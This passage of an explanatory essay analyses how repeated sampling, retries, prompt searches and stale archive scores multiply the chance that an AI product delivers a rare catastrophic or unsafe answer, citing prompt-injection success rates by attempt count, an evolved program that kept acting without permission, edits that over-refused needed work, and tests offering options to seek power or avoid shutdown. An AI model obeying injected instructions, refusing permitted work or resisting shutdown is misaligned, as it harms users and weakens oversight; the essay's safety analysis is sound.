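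The researchers then changed the rules so that permission could depend on a grant held by somebody further up. Withdrawing that grant didn't change the token, so the program relied on an out-of-date stored answer and kept acting without permission. New tests caught the failure, and the editing models could fix it quickly. But search systems of this kind keep an archive of past programs with their scores, and select from it by score.

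The researchers compared selecting by the old scores with rescoring the archive under the new rules, in 48 searches built from parts of two systems, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. The table counts searches after 60 edits. The independent tests combined events in ways the original tests did not.

| Scores | Unsafe, original tests | Fully correct, original tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
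|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Refreshed | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

All 22 unsafe programs were still in place after 100 edits. In each of those searches, the archive also held a correct program that ranked lower under the old scores. In one case the researchers traced, refreshing the scores replaced the faulty program with an existing repair before the editing model wrote anything new.

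GPT-5.6 Sol edited the programs in all 22 searches. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often failed by refusing work they should have done, but on a task using a real access-control library, Sonnet's edits led to the same problem. With the old scores, 12 of 24 searches ended with an unsafe program selected, compared with none under the current scores.

An imitator's guarantee would cover very little of this. It applies to the call in which the model writes the edit, and it compares the model with a human programmer, who might well store the result of a permission check to save time. The edited program then repeats the mistake on request after request without any new output from the model.

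It matters which programs the developer retests. In a related experiment with 72 searches, retesting only the program that the editor would revise next left 22 unsafe programs running, the same number as retesting nothing. Retesting the program due to run reduced that to zero on the original tests. Retesting isn't enough by itself, because many systems keep the current program when every proposed replacement fails. Zhang and colleagues examined 14 cases where the current program and both proposed replacements had failed. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while returning to the original correct program made all 14 safe. Returning to the original works only if it is still correct under the new rules. Otherwise the system has to pause until a program passes.

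Rechecking required 23% more test runs across the 72 searches, which still cut running costs by an average of 36% compared with the original programs. But the tasks were small, the starting programs were correct, and the researchers assumed the tests were right about the cases they covered. A prompt or scaffold in a real product often has no known-correct original to go back to, and the rules may change without anyone announcing it.

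## Adding up the selection in a whole product

A single product can select in several places. Suppose a company sells a coding assistant built on another firm's model. For each call, the model's provider draws four answers and returns the one its reward model scores highest. The company's scaffold calls the provider up to five times, stopping when the code passes some tests. The user looks at up to three results and keeps one. The code the user keeps is then selected from up to 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 draws, of which the user has seen at most three.

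### Limits that multiply

Each layer draws from whatever the layer below delivers. The probability that the provider returns a catastrophic answer is at most 4 × Q(E). The scaffold treats the provider's answers as single draws, so its limit is five times that, or 20 × Q(E), and the user's choice among three results brings it to 60 × Q(E). In the running example,

60 × 0.000010001 = 0.00060006

or about 6 in 10,000, compared with one in 100,000 for a single call.

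The layers add up to log 4 + log 5 + log 3 = 1.39 + 1.61 + 1.10 = 4.1 nats. These logarithms add because each one caps the log-ratio for every answer, unlike KL divergences, which are averages.

If the developer also picked the prompt by searching over 200 candidates from the training distribution, the expected imitation error at the winning prompt could be as high as one in 500. Sixty draws on that prompt raise the bound to 12% and bring the total selection to 9.4 nats. The original guarantee of one in 100,000 now allows a catastrophe in about one delivered answer in eight. The bound doesn't hold if a language model wrote the candidate prompts instead.

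The 12% limit applies to the average over many searches. In the earlier example, the imitator gave a catastrophic answer 10% of the time on one prompt in 10,000, and a search over 200 prompts had a 2% chance of including one of those. If every selector favoured the catastrophe, a product running on such a prompt would deliver it 99.8% of the time, and the other 98% of products would never deliver it. The average is then about 2%, well under the limit, because a 10% failure rate can rise at most tenfold, not sixtyfold.

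Most requests use far fewer than 60 draws, since scaffolds stop retrying once an answer passes and many users keep the first answer. The average number of draws can replace the maximum, but it has to be calculated from each request's total. Suppose 90% of requests need one call and one look, and the other 10% use all five calls and all three looks. Averaged over requests, that is 1.4 calls per look and 1.2 looks. Multiplying these by the provider's four samples gives 6.7 draws per request, but the true average is 9.6, because the same hard requests use the extra calls and the extra looks.

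The limit also applies per request, so if a product delivers an answer to only one request in ten, the catastrophe's share of the delivered answers can be ten times higher, about 6 in 1,000. If the scaffold shows the model its failed attempts, the factor of five no longer holds. The limit is then the sum of the catastrophe's probabilities at each attempt, which can be much larger.

### Layers that select for different things

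The true figure comes near 60 × Q(E) only if every layer chooses the catastrophe over the alternatives. The whole product's amplification factor is exactly the layers' own factors multiplied together, as long as each is measured on what the layer below delivers. A provider's reward model that prefers clear explanations, a test suite and a user who likes tidy code select for different things. If dangerous code is no better explained and no tidier than other code, the reward model and the user each contribute a factor of about 1, and only the test suite can make dangerous code more common.

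One strict layer can also offset the selection added by the others. If the provider's scorer and the user both favour the catastrophe as strongly as they can, giving factors of 4 and 3, but the scaffold's check rejects 95% of catastrophic answers and passes everything else, the product's overall factor is about 4 × 0.05 × 3 = 0.6. This is lower than the factor of 1 for a single call.

The layers reinforce one another when they favor the same answers. In the earlier example, the model agreed with users' mistaken belief in 10% of its answers, and users who regenerated until satisfied ended up with agreement 25% of the time. Suppose the provider also picks the highest-scoring of four answers, using a reward model that spreads the agreeing answers evenly over the top half of its scores. Agreement then rises to 19% before users see anything, and to 41% after they regenerate. This kind of overlap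 is likely because reward models learn from people's preferences. The scoring model that Irvine and colleagues built for Chai learned directly from which answers users regenerated.

The selection stages overlap completely if the same scorer, such as a reward model, chooses the provider's sample, decides whether an answer passes and picks the final result. Sixty draws then amount to roughly best-of-60, and an answer that the scorer badly overrates wins at every stage.

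### Who can count the draws

No single party sees all 60 draws.

| Party | Can count | Can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Samples it draws for each call, calls from each account | Which answers the developer or user kept, prompts tried on other providers' models |
| Developer | Its own retries, the prompts it tried, regenerations inside its app | The provider's discarded samples, questions a user also asks elsewhere |
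| User | The answers on their screen | Everything discarded before that |

A provider might suspect retries when one account sends the same prompt several times in a minute. But the provider can't tell from the calls whether the account is keeping one answer or using all of them.

Some coding products openly run several attempts at one task. *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's announcement of Best-of-N, a feature that lets its coding agent Codex produce several responses to a task so that the user can pick the best approach. According to *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (2026), an article on an independent blog, each attempt gets its own container, agent loop and chain of tool calls. Each draw is therefore a whole agent run, which may contain many model calls and retries.

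Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, has a /best-of-n command that gives one task to several different models, each working in a separate copy of the project. With different models, the limit is the sum of their individual probabilities, so a model much worse than the others accounts for most of it. If two models each produce the catastrophe once in 100,000 runs and a third does so once in 1,000, the limit is about one in 1,000, a hundred times higher than for either of the better models alone.

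Cursor says in its announcement of the feature that a parent agent comments on the results, and that the user can pick one or ask the agent to merge parts of several. The limit for selection does not cover merging, because the merged code may be something no model wrote. For example, one candidate might move a permission check from file A to file B, while a second leaves it in file A. A merge that took file A from the first candidate and file B from the second would contain no check.

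### Using every draw or keeping one

Under the running guarantee, a product that answers a hundred million requests with one draw each could deliver about a thousand catastrophes. This total comes from exposure. Every draw is delivered, so catastrophes accumulate with use, but the rate per delivered answer stays at one in 100,000. Selection raises that rate.

At 60 draws per request, the product makes six billion draws, and up to 60,000 of them are catastrophic. How many of those reach a user depends on the selectors. If they are no more or less likely to pick a catastrophic draw than any other, about a thousand do, the same as with one draw per request. If they always pick a catastrophic draw when there is one, nearly all do. But if each draw is an agent's run that acts on the world before anyone judges it, all 60,000 catastrophes happen whatever the selectors pick.

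A test can rank models differently depending on whether it counts tasks completed at least once or tasks completed on every attempt. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out banking tasks, ran 25 tasks eight times each. In one setting, a Gemini model fully completed 19 tasks at least once, and Claude Opus completed 17. But Opus completed six tasks on all eight attempts, and Gemini completed none on all eight. Gemini would therefore do better in a pipeline that runs eight attempts and can recognise a success, but a bank that acts on every attempt would do better with Opus.

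The same split applies to harm. For a fixed prompt with a probability p of some event in each draw, the chance of at least one event in k independent draws is

1 − (1−p)ᵏ

With exposure, this is the chance that something goes wrong at least once, and with selection it is the chance that the delivered answer is in E, assuming the selector always prefers answers in E.

### One prompt and many prompts

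The formula needs the same p every time. Benchmarks average over prompts with very different values of p, and the average behaves differently.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain a puzzle from two 2024 studies. In one, models attempted maths problems repeatedly, and in the other, researchers repeatedly tried to get models to break their safety rules. In both, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law, a·k⁻ᵇ, where k is the number of attempts and a and b are constants. For a single prompt, however, the formula above implies that this quantity should shrink exponentially, roughly as (1−p)ᵏ.

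Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the data, which covered 128 maths problems and 159 harmful requests. On each individual prompt, the shortfall shrank exponentially, as expected. The power law came from combining prompts with different success probabilities p. After k attempts, most prompts with p well above 1/k have succeeded, so the rest mainly have p below about 1/k. If the share of prompts with p below a small value x is proportional to xᵇ, the overall shortfall shrinks like k⁻ᵇ. They prove that this condition on the smallest probabilities is sufficient for the power law and, under mild assumptions, necessary.

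For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, the average success rate after k attempts is k/(k+1). This gives 50% after one attempt, 91% after ten and 99% after a hundred. A single prompt with p = 50% would reach 99.9% after ten attempts.

In the study of harmful requests, one model, Llama 3 8B, failed faster than the power law would give. Every request succeeded against it within the sampling budget, so no nearly impossible prompts slowed the average.

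When b is small, raising the retry cap reduces the shortfall slowly while still raising the limit on amplification. With b = 0.5, halving the remaining shortfall takes four times as many draws, which adds 1.4 nats to that limit.

Because of the mixture, the average failure rate alone isn't enough to predict how often repeated attempts will produce a failure. As with the pharmacists, if the average is 1%, a hundred attempts could produce at least one failure on only 1% of prompts or on 63% of them.

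### Forecasting from a small test

A developer can learn more by estimating p for each query than by counting failures in an ordinary test. Such a test draws one answer per query, so a query that produces a harmful answer one time in 10,000 almost always looks the same as one that never does. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls p the elicitation probability of a query. The paper estimates it either by computing the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful output, which takes a single pass through the network, or by drawing many answers and counting the harmful ones.

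If a product answers n queries once each, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−pₙ)

which they call the aggregate risk. Much of it often comes from a few queries with unusually high p, and a small test is unlikely to contain them. Their method estimates those missing queries from the worst ones in the test. It converts each p to a score, −log(−log p). For a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line once the score is high enough. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after one of the standard distributions in the statistics of extremes.

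Because the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Then −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor again gives a probability of 0.56% for the worst query in 10,000, and applying it once more gives 2.1% for the worst in 100,000.

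Most of the tests concerned information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each, and Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, so this experiment, unlike most on selection, includes models close to pure imitators.

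The Gumbel-tail method's forecasts of the worst query were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. They came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, or 86% when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000. A simpler method, which assumed that the scores followed a normal distribution, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. Forecasts of aggregate risk, made from 1,000 queries for up to 500,000, were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 20.

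These errors are large if we need to decide whether p is one in 1,000 or one in 20,000, but an ordinary test of 1,000 queries with no failures gives no estimate of p.

The method did better in a second setting, where the probabilities were higher. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer writes, and asked multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of the bad option were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. A choice between two written options may be weak evidence of what a model does when it acts freely.

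The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond their tests, but going from 1,000 test queries to a hundred million requests means extrapolating by five. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but checking it at that scale would cost too much. They also assume that later queries resemble the test queries, which fails when people adapt their requests to the model. Each line is based on only ten points, so an unlucky test set can change the forecast substantially.

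The same forecast can apply to a prompt search, because the worst query among 200 is the worst prompt that a search over 200 randomly drawn candidates could select. In the invented example, that prompt's elicitation probability would be about one in 4,700.

The aggregate-risk formula assumes one answer per query, so it accounts only for exposure. For the product with 60 draws, replacing each p with 1 − (1−p)⁶⁰ gives the worst case with selection included. The query with a probability of 0.56% then has a probability of as much as 29%. Sampling from the whole product and counting how often it delivers a harmful answer is more accurate.

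### Failure rates by number of attempts

AI companies publish system cards, which report the tests they ran on a new model. Some of the 2026 cards give failure rates for more than one attempt, mainly for prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, and hopes the agent will obey them. An attacker who can retry until one attempt works is the worst kind of selector, because he selects for the agent's failures.

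Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results from a benchmark that Anthropic built with the security firm Gray Swan, two government institutes and other developers. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The rates were 0.5% and 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8, and 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attack on GPT-5.6 Sol had the same chance of success, its rate would have reached 38% within 15 attempts, so some attacks must work much more often than others. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

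The card also covers tests in which the attacker had been optimised on the test scenarios or the attacks came from professional testers. For each, Anthropic reports the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The table gives results for Opus 5 with extended thinking (written reasoning before it answers) and no added safeguards. The last column is calculated here from the share of attempts.

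| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Expected if all scenarios were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) | 67% |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) | 66% |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (9%) | 31% |

Attacks on coding and computer use succeed at almost the same rate per attempt, but a persistent attacker would succeed in a third of the coding scenarios and in only one of the computer-use scenarios, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. A customer whose use of the model resembled that scenario would face 14 times the published average risk. Other computer-use customers might face almost none, though 200 attempts without a success can't rule out a rate of up to 1.5%.

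With Anthropic's strongest set of added safeguards, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. With a weaker set, coding failures fell to 0.18% of attempts and 4 of 40 scenarios.

Older figures follow the same pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a Gray Swan test found that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. The three points lie fairly close to a power law. If the last part of the curve continued, the success rate within a thousand attempts would be about 82%, but three points are too few to rely on. VentureBeat reports from the card for Claude Opus 4.6 that attacks in one computer-use setting succeeded 17.8% of the time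 on one attempt and 78.6% within 200, or 57.1% within 200 with safeguards. In a coding setting, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

Other companies report less. VentureBeat says that OpenAI gives a single robustness score per model, 0.963 for GPT-5.5 and 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking, and that Google and Meta give no number in their cards. If 0.963 means that 3.7% of attempts succeed, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts could be from 3.7% to 31%, depending on whether the successes cluster on a few prompts. VentureBeat also warns against comparing OpenAI's score with Anthropic's rates, because OpenAI tested known attacks while Anthropic's attackers adapted to the model.

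These are tests of deliberate attacks, and an ordinary user's regenerations or a pipeline's retries won't produce harmful outputs at the same rates. But a developer could report any harm the same way, by giving the rate per attempt and the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful output within k attempts.

### The scaffold changes the single-call rate too

The multiplications so far all start from Q(E), the probability of E in one call to the model. A scaffold can change Q(E) before any selection happens, because it rewrites the model's input.

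*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured this with six leading models, four safety benchmarks and 60,112 scored answers. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and whether a model refuses the right requests. Each model answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop with simple tools. In the second, another copy of the model criticised the model's answer, which the model could then revise once. The third, map-reduce, split each question into parts, answered them in separate calls and combined the results.

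The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. For the ReAct and critic scaffolds, the average change was within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating results as equivalent. But the effects varied widely between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. Across all four benchmarks, it reduced Opus's safe answers from 85.2% to 69.7%. This roughly doubled the rate of unsafe answers, which is the most that choosing the worse of two direct answers every time could do.

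None of the scaffolds drew several answers and kept the best, and nearly all the models ran at temperature 0, so these changes are in the single-call rate and don't come from selection. If a developer measured the rate by testing Opus directly, multiplied it by the number of draws and then deployed the model inside map-reduce, the single-call rate they started from would be half the correct one.

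Part of the drop comes from how the benchmarks work. Three of the four use multiple-choice questions, and map-reduce usually lost the answer options when it split a question, so the separate calls answered an open question. Gringras found that changing the format of otherwise identical questions moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 points, although some of that came from scoring the two formats differently. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in results, and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build most of the testing software, and recommends that an independent team repeat the study with a different model. With Opus left out, the effect of map-reduce was still 5.6 points, down from 7.3.

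Gringras concludes that developers need to test each model in each configuration, and that a single combined safety score is too unreliable a basis for deciding whether to release a model. Selection strengthens the case for testing the whole product, because an end-to-end test measures the changed Q(E) and the layers' amplification together. Testers don't need to know how many samples the provider discards. The test also uses the chosen prompt, so the factor of 200 from the search no longer matters, provided the test questions are new.

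Such a test takes more model calls than testing the model alone. Showing that the product's rate is below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean answers, the same as for a fixed prompt, but at up to 60 draws per answer, the test could take 18 million calls. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes up to 180,000 calls.

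## How to word a guarantee that covers selection

A test of a whole product shows how often it delivered harmful answers during the test. A provider promising anything about future answers also has to decide which answers the promise covers. The promise could cover only single calls, or every delivered answer up to a cap on the number of draws. It could also compare the product with a person whose drafts go through the same selection, or apply only to users who take reasonable care. The table applies these four wordings to the running example, for a product that selects from 60 draws.

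| Wording | Promise | What someone has to know | Limit on the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per call | An answer drawn once, with no selection, is in E with probability at most H(E) + δ | δ | 1 in 100,000, for unselected answers only |
| Capped | An answer selected from at most N draws is in E with probability at most N(H(E) + δ) | δ and the number of draws | 6 in 10,000 |
| Matched | The product is at most e^(3ε) times as likely to deliver E as a person whose drafts go through the same selection | A ratio bound in both directions, and the rule for when to stop drawing | About 1 in 2 million, if the ratio bound lets probabilities double |
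| Conduct | A careful user gets an answer in E with probability at most κ | δ, the number of draws, and what the user would have got from people | 6 in 10,000, for careful users only |

### Single calls only

A provider can offer the per-call wording without knowing anything about its customers. For prompts like those in training, the promise stays true however many answers customers draw, because it excludes selected answers. But most people receive selected answers and are likely to assume that the figure of one in 100,000 applies to those answers.

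The same thing has happened in privacy research. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one person's record in its data multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^ε, where ε is the privacy loss. Developers usually train a private model many times with different settings and keep the best version. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, note that developers still commonly search these settings exhaustively but count only the privacy loss of a single run.

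The choice of settings can reveal information about the data even if the final run is private. In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, Papernot and Steinke (2021) trained a simple classifier on 40 invented data points, then added eight unusual ones. The extra points changed which setting gave the best accuracy, so anyone who saw the chosen setting could guess whether those points were in the data. They suggest that developers who find the full guarantee too weak could state two guarantees, one for a single run and one for the whole procedure. AI providers could also state both, because developers who add their own retries need a single-call figure to multiply by the number of calls.

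### A cap on the number of draws

The capped wording covers the answer that the user keeps, whatever the selectors prefer.

The promise depends on enforcing the cap. Each task needs an identifier that every layer of the product passes on, and a counter that includes discarded draws. The layers don't have to see each other's discards. If the model's provider publishes a limit of four samples per call, and the developer's scaffold and the user together make at most 15 calls, the developer can multiply the two to get a cap of 60 draws. Outsiders can check the cap only if each layer logs its draws. The logs also allow a tighter figure based on the average number of draws. The earlier average of 9.6 per request would give a limit of about one in 10,000.

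A cap can fail even if every layer stays within it, because a user who asks the same question again in a new chat starts a new counter. Multiplying by N is also wrong if the scaffold shows the model its failed attempts or if an optimiser wrote the prompt.

### A person whose drafts go through the same selection

The matched wording compares the imitator with a person under the same prompt, scorer and number of drafts. It suits an imitator guaranteed to give every answer with a probability between e^−ε and e^ε times the person's.

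Even if the number of drafts is fixed, selection can turn a small ε into a large ratio. Papernot and Steinke analyse a case with two outcomes that applies directly here. Suppose a person answers some question poorly one time in three and the imitator does so two times in three, which is twice as often (ε = 0.69). If a scorer picks the best of ten drafts, it delivers a poor answer only when all ten are poor. That happens once in 59,049 tries for the person and about once in 58 for the imitator, so the imitator is 1,024 times as likely to deliver a poor answer. With n drafts the ratio can reach e^(nε).

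Liu and Talwar (2018), in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, found that drawing a random number of times prevents this growth. After each draw, their procedure either stops, with probability γ, and returns the highest-scoring answer so far, or draws again. The number of draws is geometrically distributed with mean 1/γ. If a single draw has a privacy loss of ε, the whole procedure has a loss of at most 3ε, however small γ is. Israel's Ministry of Health used the method to release data on 2014 births.

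Differential privacy compares one algorithm's outputs on two datasets. But Liu and Talwar's proof uses only the fact that the two output distributions are within a factor of e^ε of each other, so it should work equally well for the drafts of a person and an imitator. They don't discuss imitation, so this transfer is an inference from their proof and not a result they claim. For an answer with probability π in a single draw and rank F, ignoring ties, the argument is:

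1. The loop makes exactly j draws with probability γ(1−γ)ʲ⁻¹, and the best of j draws is this answer with probability jπFʲ⁻¹.
2. Adding up over j gives the answer's probability after selection, γπ / (γ + (1−γ)(1−F))².
3. Replacing the person with the imitator changes π by at most a factor of e^ε. It changes 1−F, the chance that a draw scores higher, by at most the same factor, so the bracket also changes by at most e^ε.
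4. The formula squares the bracket, so the selected probability changes by at most e^ε × e^(2ε) = e^(3ε).

For the question with the poor answer, stopping at random after an average of ten draws lowers the ratio to 3.5, within the limit of 8. But the person delivers the poor answer 4.8% of the time and the imitator 16.7%, both far more often than with exactly ten draws, because one loop in ten stops after a single draw.

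Talwar (2024), in *Privacy-Computation trade-offs in Private Repetition and Metaselection*, proves that extra computation of this kind is unavoidable. If half of all draws are good, the best of 20 is bad only about once in a million tries. Any method that keeps the loss within a constant multiple of ε needs far more than 20 draws to be that reliable, and Liu and Talwar's method needs about a million on average.

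The factor of three is also close to the true worst case. Xiang and colleagues constructed an algorithm with three possible outputs. Its privacy loss is 1 per run and 2.96 after selection. On one of two datasets, the middle-ranked output is 2.7 times as likely as on the other, and the top-ranked output is 2.7 times less likely. After selection, the middle-ranked output is 19 times as likely. An imitator that gives mediocre answers more often than a person and excellent ones less often would show the same effect.

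Papernot and Steinke reduced the loss to 2ε by drawing the number of attempts from a logarithmic distribution, which gives very small numbers more often than the geometric distribution does. With an average of 60 attempts, the loop stops after one attempt 17% of the time, compared with 1.7% under the geometric rule.

In the running example, suppose the ratio guarantee lets any probability double or halve, and the loop makes 60 draws on average. A person whose drafts went through this loop would have at most a 60 in a billion chance of delivering the catastrophe. The imitator's limit is eight times that, about one in 2 million. Multiplying the average number of draws by the imitator's own probability of the catastrophe on each draw gives a tighter limit, about one in 8 million.

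The matched wording is more useful when the selector screens out the catastrophe. If catastrophic answers always rank last, the person delivers one only when the loop stops after one draw, with probability about one in 60 billion. The imitator's probability is at most one in 7.5 billion, so a screen that works on human drafts also works on the imitator's, to within a factor of eight. Compared with a person who answers only once, the imitator can still be up to 1/γ times as likely to deliver some answers, on top of the factor e^ε. At the top rank, the formula in step 2 becomes π/γ.

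Retry loops don't need a random number of draws. Liu and Talwar show that an uncapped loop that stops at the first draw to clear a fixed threshold has a loss of 2ε. By the same reasoning, the factor e^(2ε) holds for every answer delivered by a loop with a fixed retry cap. If the imitator passes the check less often than the person, its extra retries make each passing answer more likely to be delivered, but by no more than the factor by which its pass rate is lower. Only the chance of delivering nothing can differ by more, and that is usually harmless.

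These results need a ratio guarantee in both directions, and nobody has one for a language model. If we know only δ, the additive error still grows with the average number of draws. Papernot and Steinke prove this kind of limit for a random number of draws, and with 60 draws it again gives 6 in 10,000. The cautious imitator that asks its demonstrator for help has the guarantee in only one direction. Its chance of any act is at most twice hers, but it can be much less likely than she is to give a good answer, and step 3 assumes that it isn't. Papernot and Steinke also warn that their results don't immediately apply to searches that choose each candidate in light of earlier ones. Prompt optimisers such as GEPA and retry loops that keep earlier failures in the prompt are searches of this kind.

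### A promise to careful users

Copyright researchers have tried to make a promise that depends on the user's conduct, starting from a plain ratio guarantee. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, by Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak, defines a property called near access-freeness. For each copyrighted work, the definition compares a model with a safe model trained without access to that work. The model is near access-free, with parameter k, if no output to any prompt is more than 2^k times as likely as under the safe model. A safe model would almost never reproduce a long work by accident, so a near access-free one should almost never do so either.

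*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* proves that such a model can still let a user copy its training data word for word. In the counterexample, the training data is a string of L bits. The model treats each prompt as a position in the string and replies with one bit, which matches the stored bit slightly more than half the time. The safe model replies with a fair coin toss. With k = 0.1, the model gives the stored bit about 53.6% of the time, so no reply is more than about 1.07 times as likely as it is under the safe model. Each reply therefore satisfies the definition, but a user who asks about every position many times and takes the majority reply for each can recover the entire string.

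The proof shows only that a number of queries polynomial in L and 1/k is enough to recover everything with a probability above 99%. For a text of 1,000 words, which is about 48,000 bits, a standard bound on majority votes gives about 6,000 queries per bit when k = 0.1, or nearly 300 million in all. When k = 1, the model can return the stored bit every time and still be only twice as likely as the coin to give that reply, so 48,000 queries are enough.

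This user combines replies instead of choosing the best one, and a cap on queries limits both methods. The ratios multiply across queries, so N queries can make any result at most 2^(kN) times as likely. At k = 0.1, a hundred queries allow a factor of about 1,000, and 300 million allow a factor so large that the guarantee is useless.

A single prompt can be enough to extract a memorised text if k is allowed to vary between prompts, as in one method that Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed. The method trains two models on separate halves of the data, takes the smaller of their two probabilities for each output, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one model has memorised a book and always returns it when given a description of the book's ideas, while the other gives every text a tiny probability above zero. Only the book then has a probability above zero in both models, so the combined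 model returns it every time. The theorem for this method still holds, because it permits a very large k on that prompt. A guarantee should therefore state which prompts its value of k covers.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* replaces near access-freeness with a guarantee for careful users. The "clean room" is a hypothetical setting where the user does exactly what she does now, but the model has learned nothing from a particular copyrighted work. She is β-blameless if her probability of producing something substantially similar to the work there is at most β. A training method meets the guarantee if every β-blameless user has a probability of at most κ of copying any protected work from the real model, however many prompts she writes. Differentially private training achieves this if no copyrighted work influences more than one item in the training data. κ is then roughly e^ε × β × the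 number of copyrighted works that the data draws on.

With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, someone writing a wedding toast who accepted a 10% risk of copying would need a β of about three in a billion. A novelist who accepted a risk of one in a billion would need about three in 10¹⁷. The paper's printed figures, one in a million for the toast and one in 10¹⁵ for the novel, are looser than its formula gives. Its author conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, so the guarantee might barely cover the toast, but not the novel.

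For an imitator, the clean room could be a conversation in which a person who forgets each request answers all of the user's prompts. A careful user would then be one whose probability of getting the catastrophe in that conversation is at most β. If δ applies to the prompts she writes, replacing the person with N calls to the imitator raises that probability to at most β + Nδ. With 60 draws, β is at most 60 in a billion, and the total is again 6 in 10,000. Careful conduct lowers β but not the imitation error Nδ, so the conduct wording also needs a cap on calls.

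### Is the user responsible for selecting?

One view is that a user who keeps drawing answers is responsible for what turns up, because each draw met its guarantee. The user saw the answers, chose to continue and knows why they kept the one they did, whereas the provider can see at most that somebody asked again. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* makes the related argument that even a safe model would print a protected text if a user pasted it into the prompt and asked for it, and that nobody would blame a word processor for doing the same. A provider also can't promise anything useful about unlimited draws, because any answer with nonzero probability will eventually appear.

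The opposing view is that users often can't tell which answer is harmful. Someone who regenerates code until it is easy to read may not know that the readable version has a security flaw. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* argues that making users liable for all copying would be neither just nor effective, because punishment can't lead people to avoid what they can't detect. The provider also supplies the regenerate button, and in many products companies make most of the draws out of the user's sight. In the counterexample with the biased bits, the same user recovers any dataset without knowing its contents, so the copied text can only have come from the model.

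Comparing the imitator with people resolves part of this disagreement. Suppose people grant a request 1% of the time, and a user who asks the imitator a hundred times eventually succeeds. Asking a hundred people, none of whom knew about the other requests, would also have worked 63% of the time, so the user's persistence explains the result. Suppose instead that a user draws 100,000 answers and gets a catastrophe that people would produce once in a billion answers. The chance of this would have been one in 10,000 with people, but it is 63% with an imitator that only just meets its guarantee. Imitation error explains nearly all of that chance, so the provider bears more responsibility, even if the user was deliberately looking for the catastrophe and deserves blame.

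But nobody can make this comparison for a real user. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* concedes that nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. It proposes that the model's provider should pay for infringement if the copied work appears too often in the training data, which experts can check. A rule for selection could rely on the log of draws in the same way. The provider would be liable for harm within the cap, and a user who bypassed the cap would be liable for what they found.

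The conduct wording has another weakness as a safety guarantee. In copyright, it reassures the user, who fears being sued. But a catastrophe mostly harms other people, and they gain little from a promise that lapses when a user behaves badly.

### When the multiplied bound is too large to be useful

Critics of the capped wording can point out that multiplied bounds soon become too high to be useful. Sixty draws on a prompt chosen from 200 random candidates gave a limit of 12%, and a customer learns almost nothing from reading that the chance of a catastrophe is at most 12%. With 100,000 draws on an ordinary prompt, the limit reaches 100%.

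The usual reply is to measure the amplification factor and use it in place of N. In the earlier example, none of 300 harmful answers ranked above the 95th percentile, which limited the factor for best-of-100 to about 1.6. This lowers the running example's limit from one in 1,000 to about 1.6 in 100,000.

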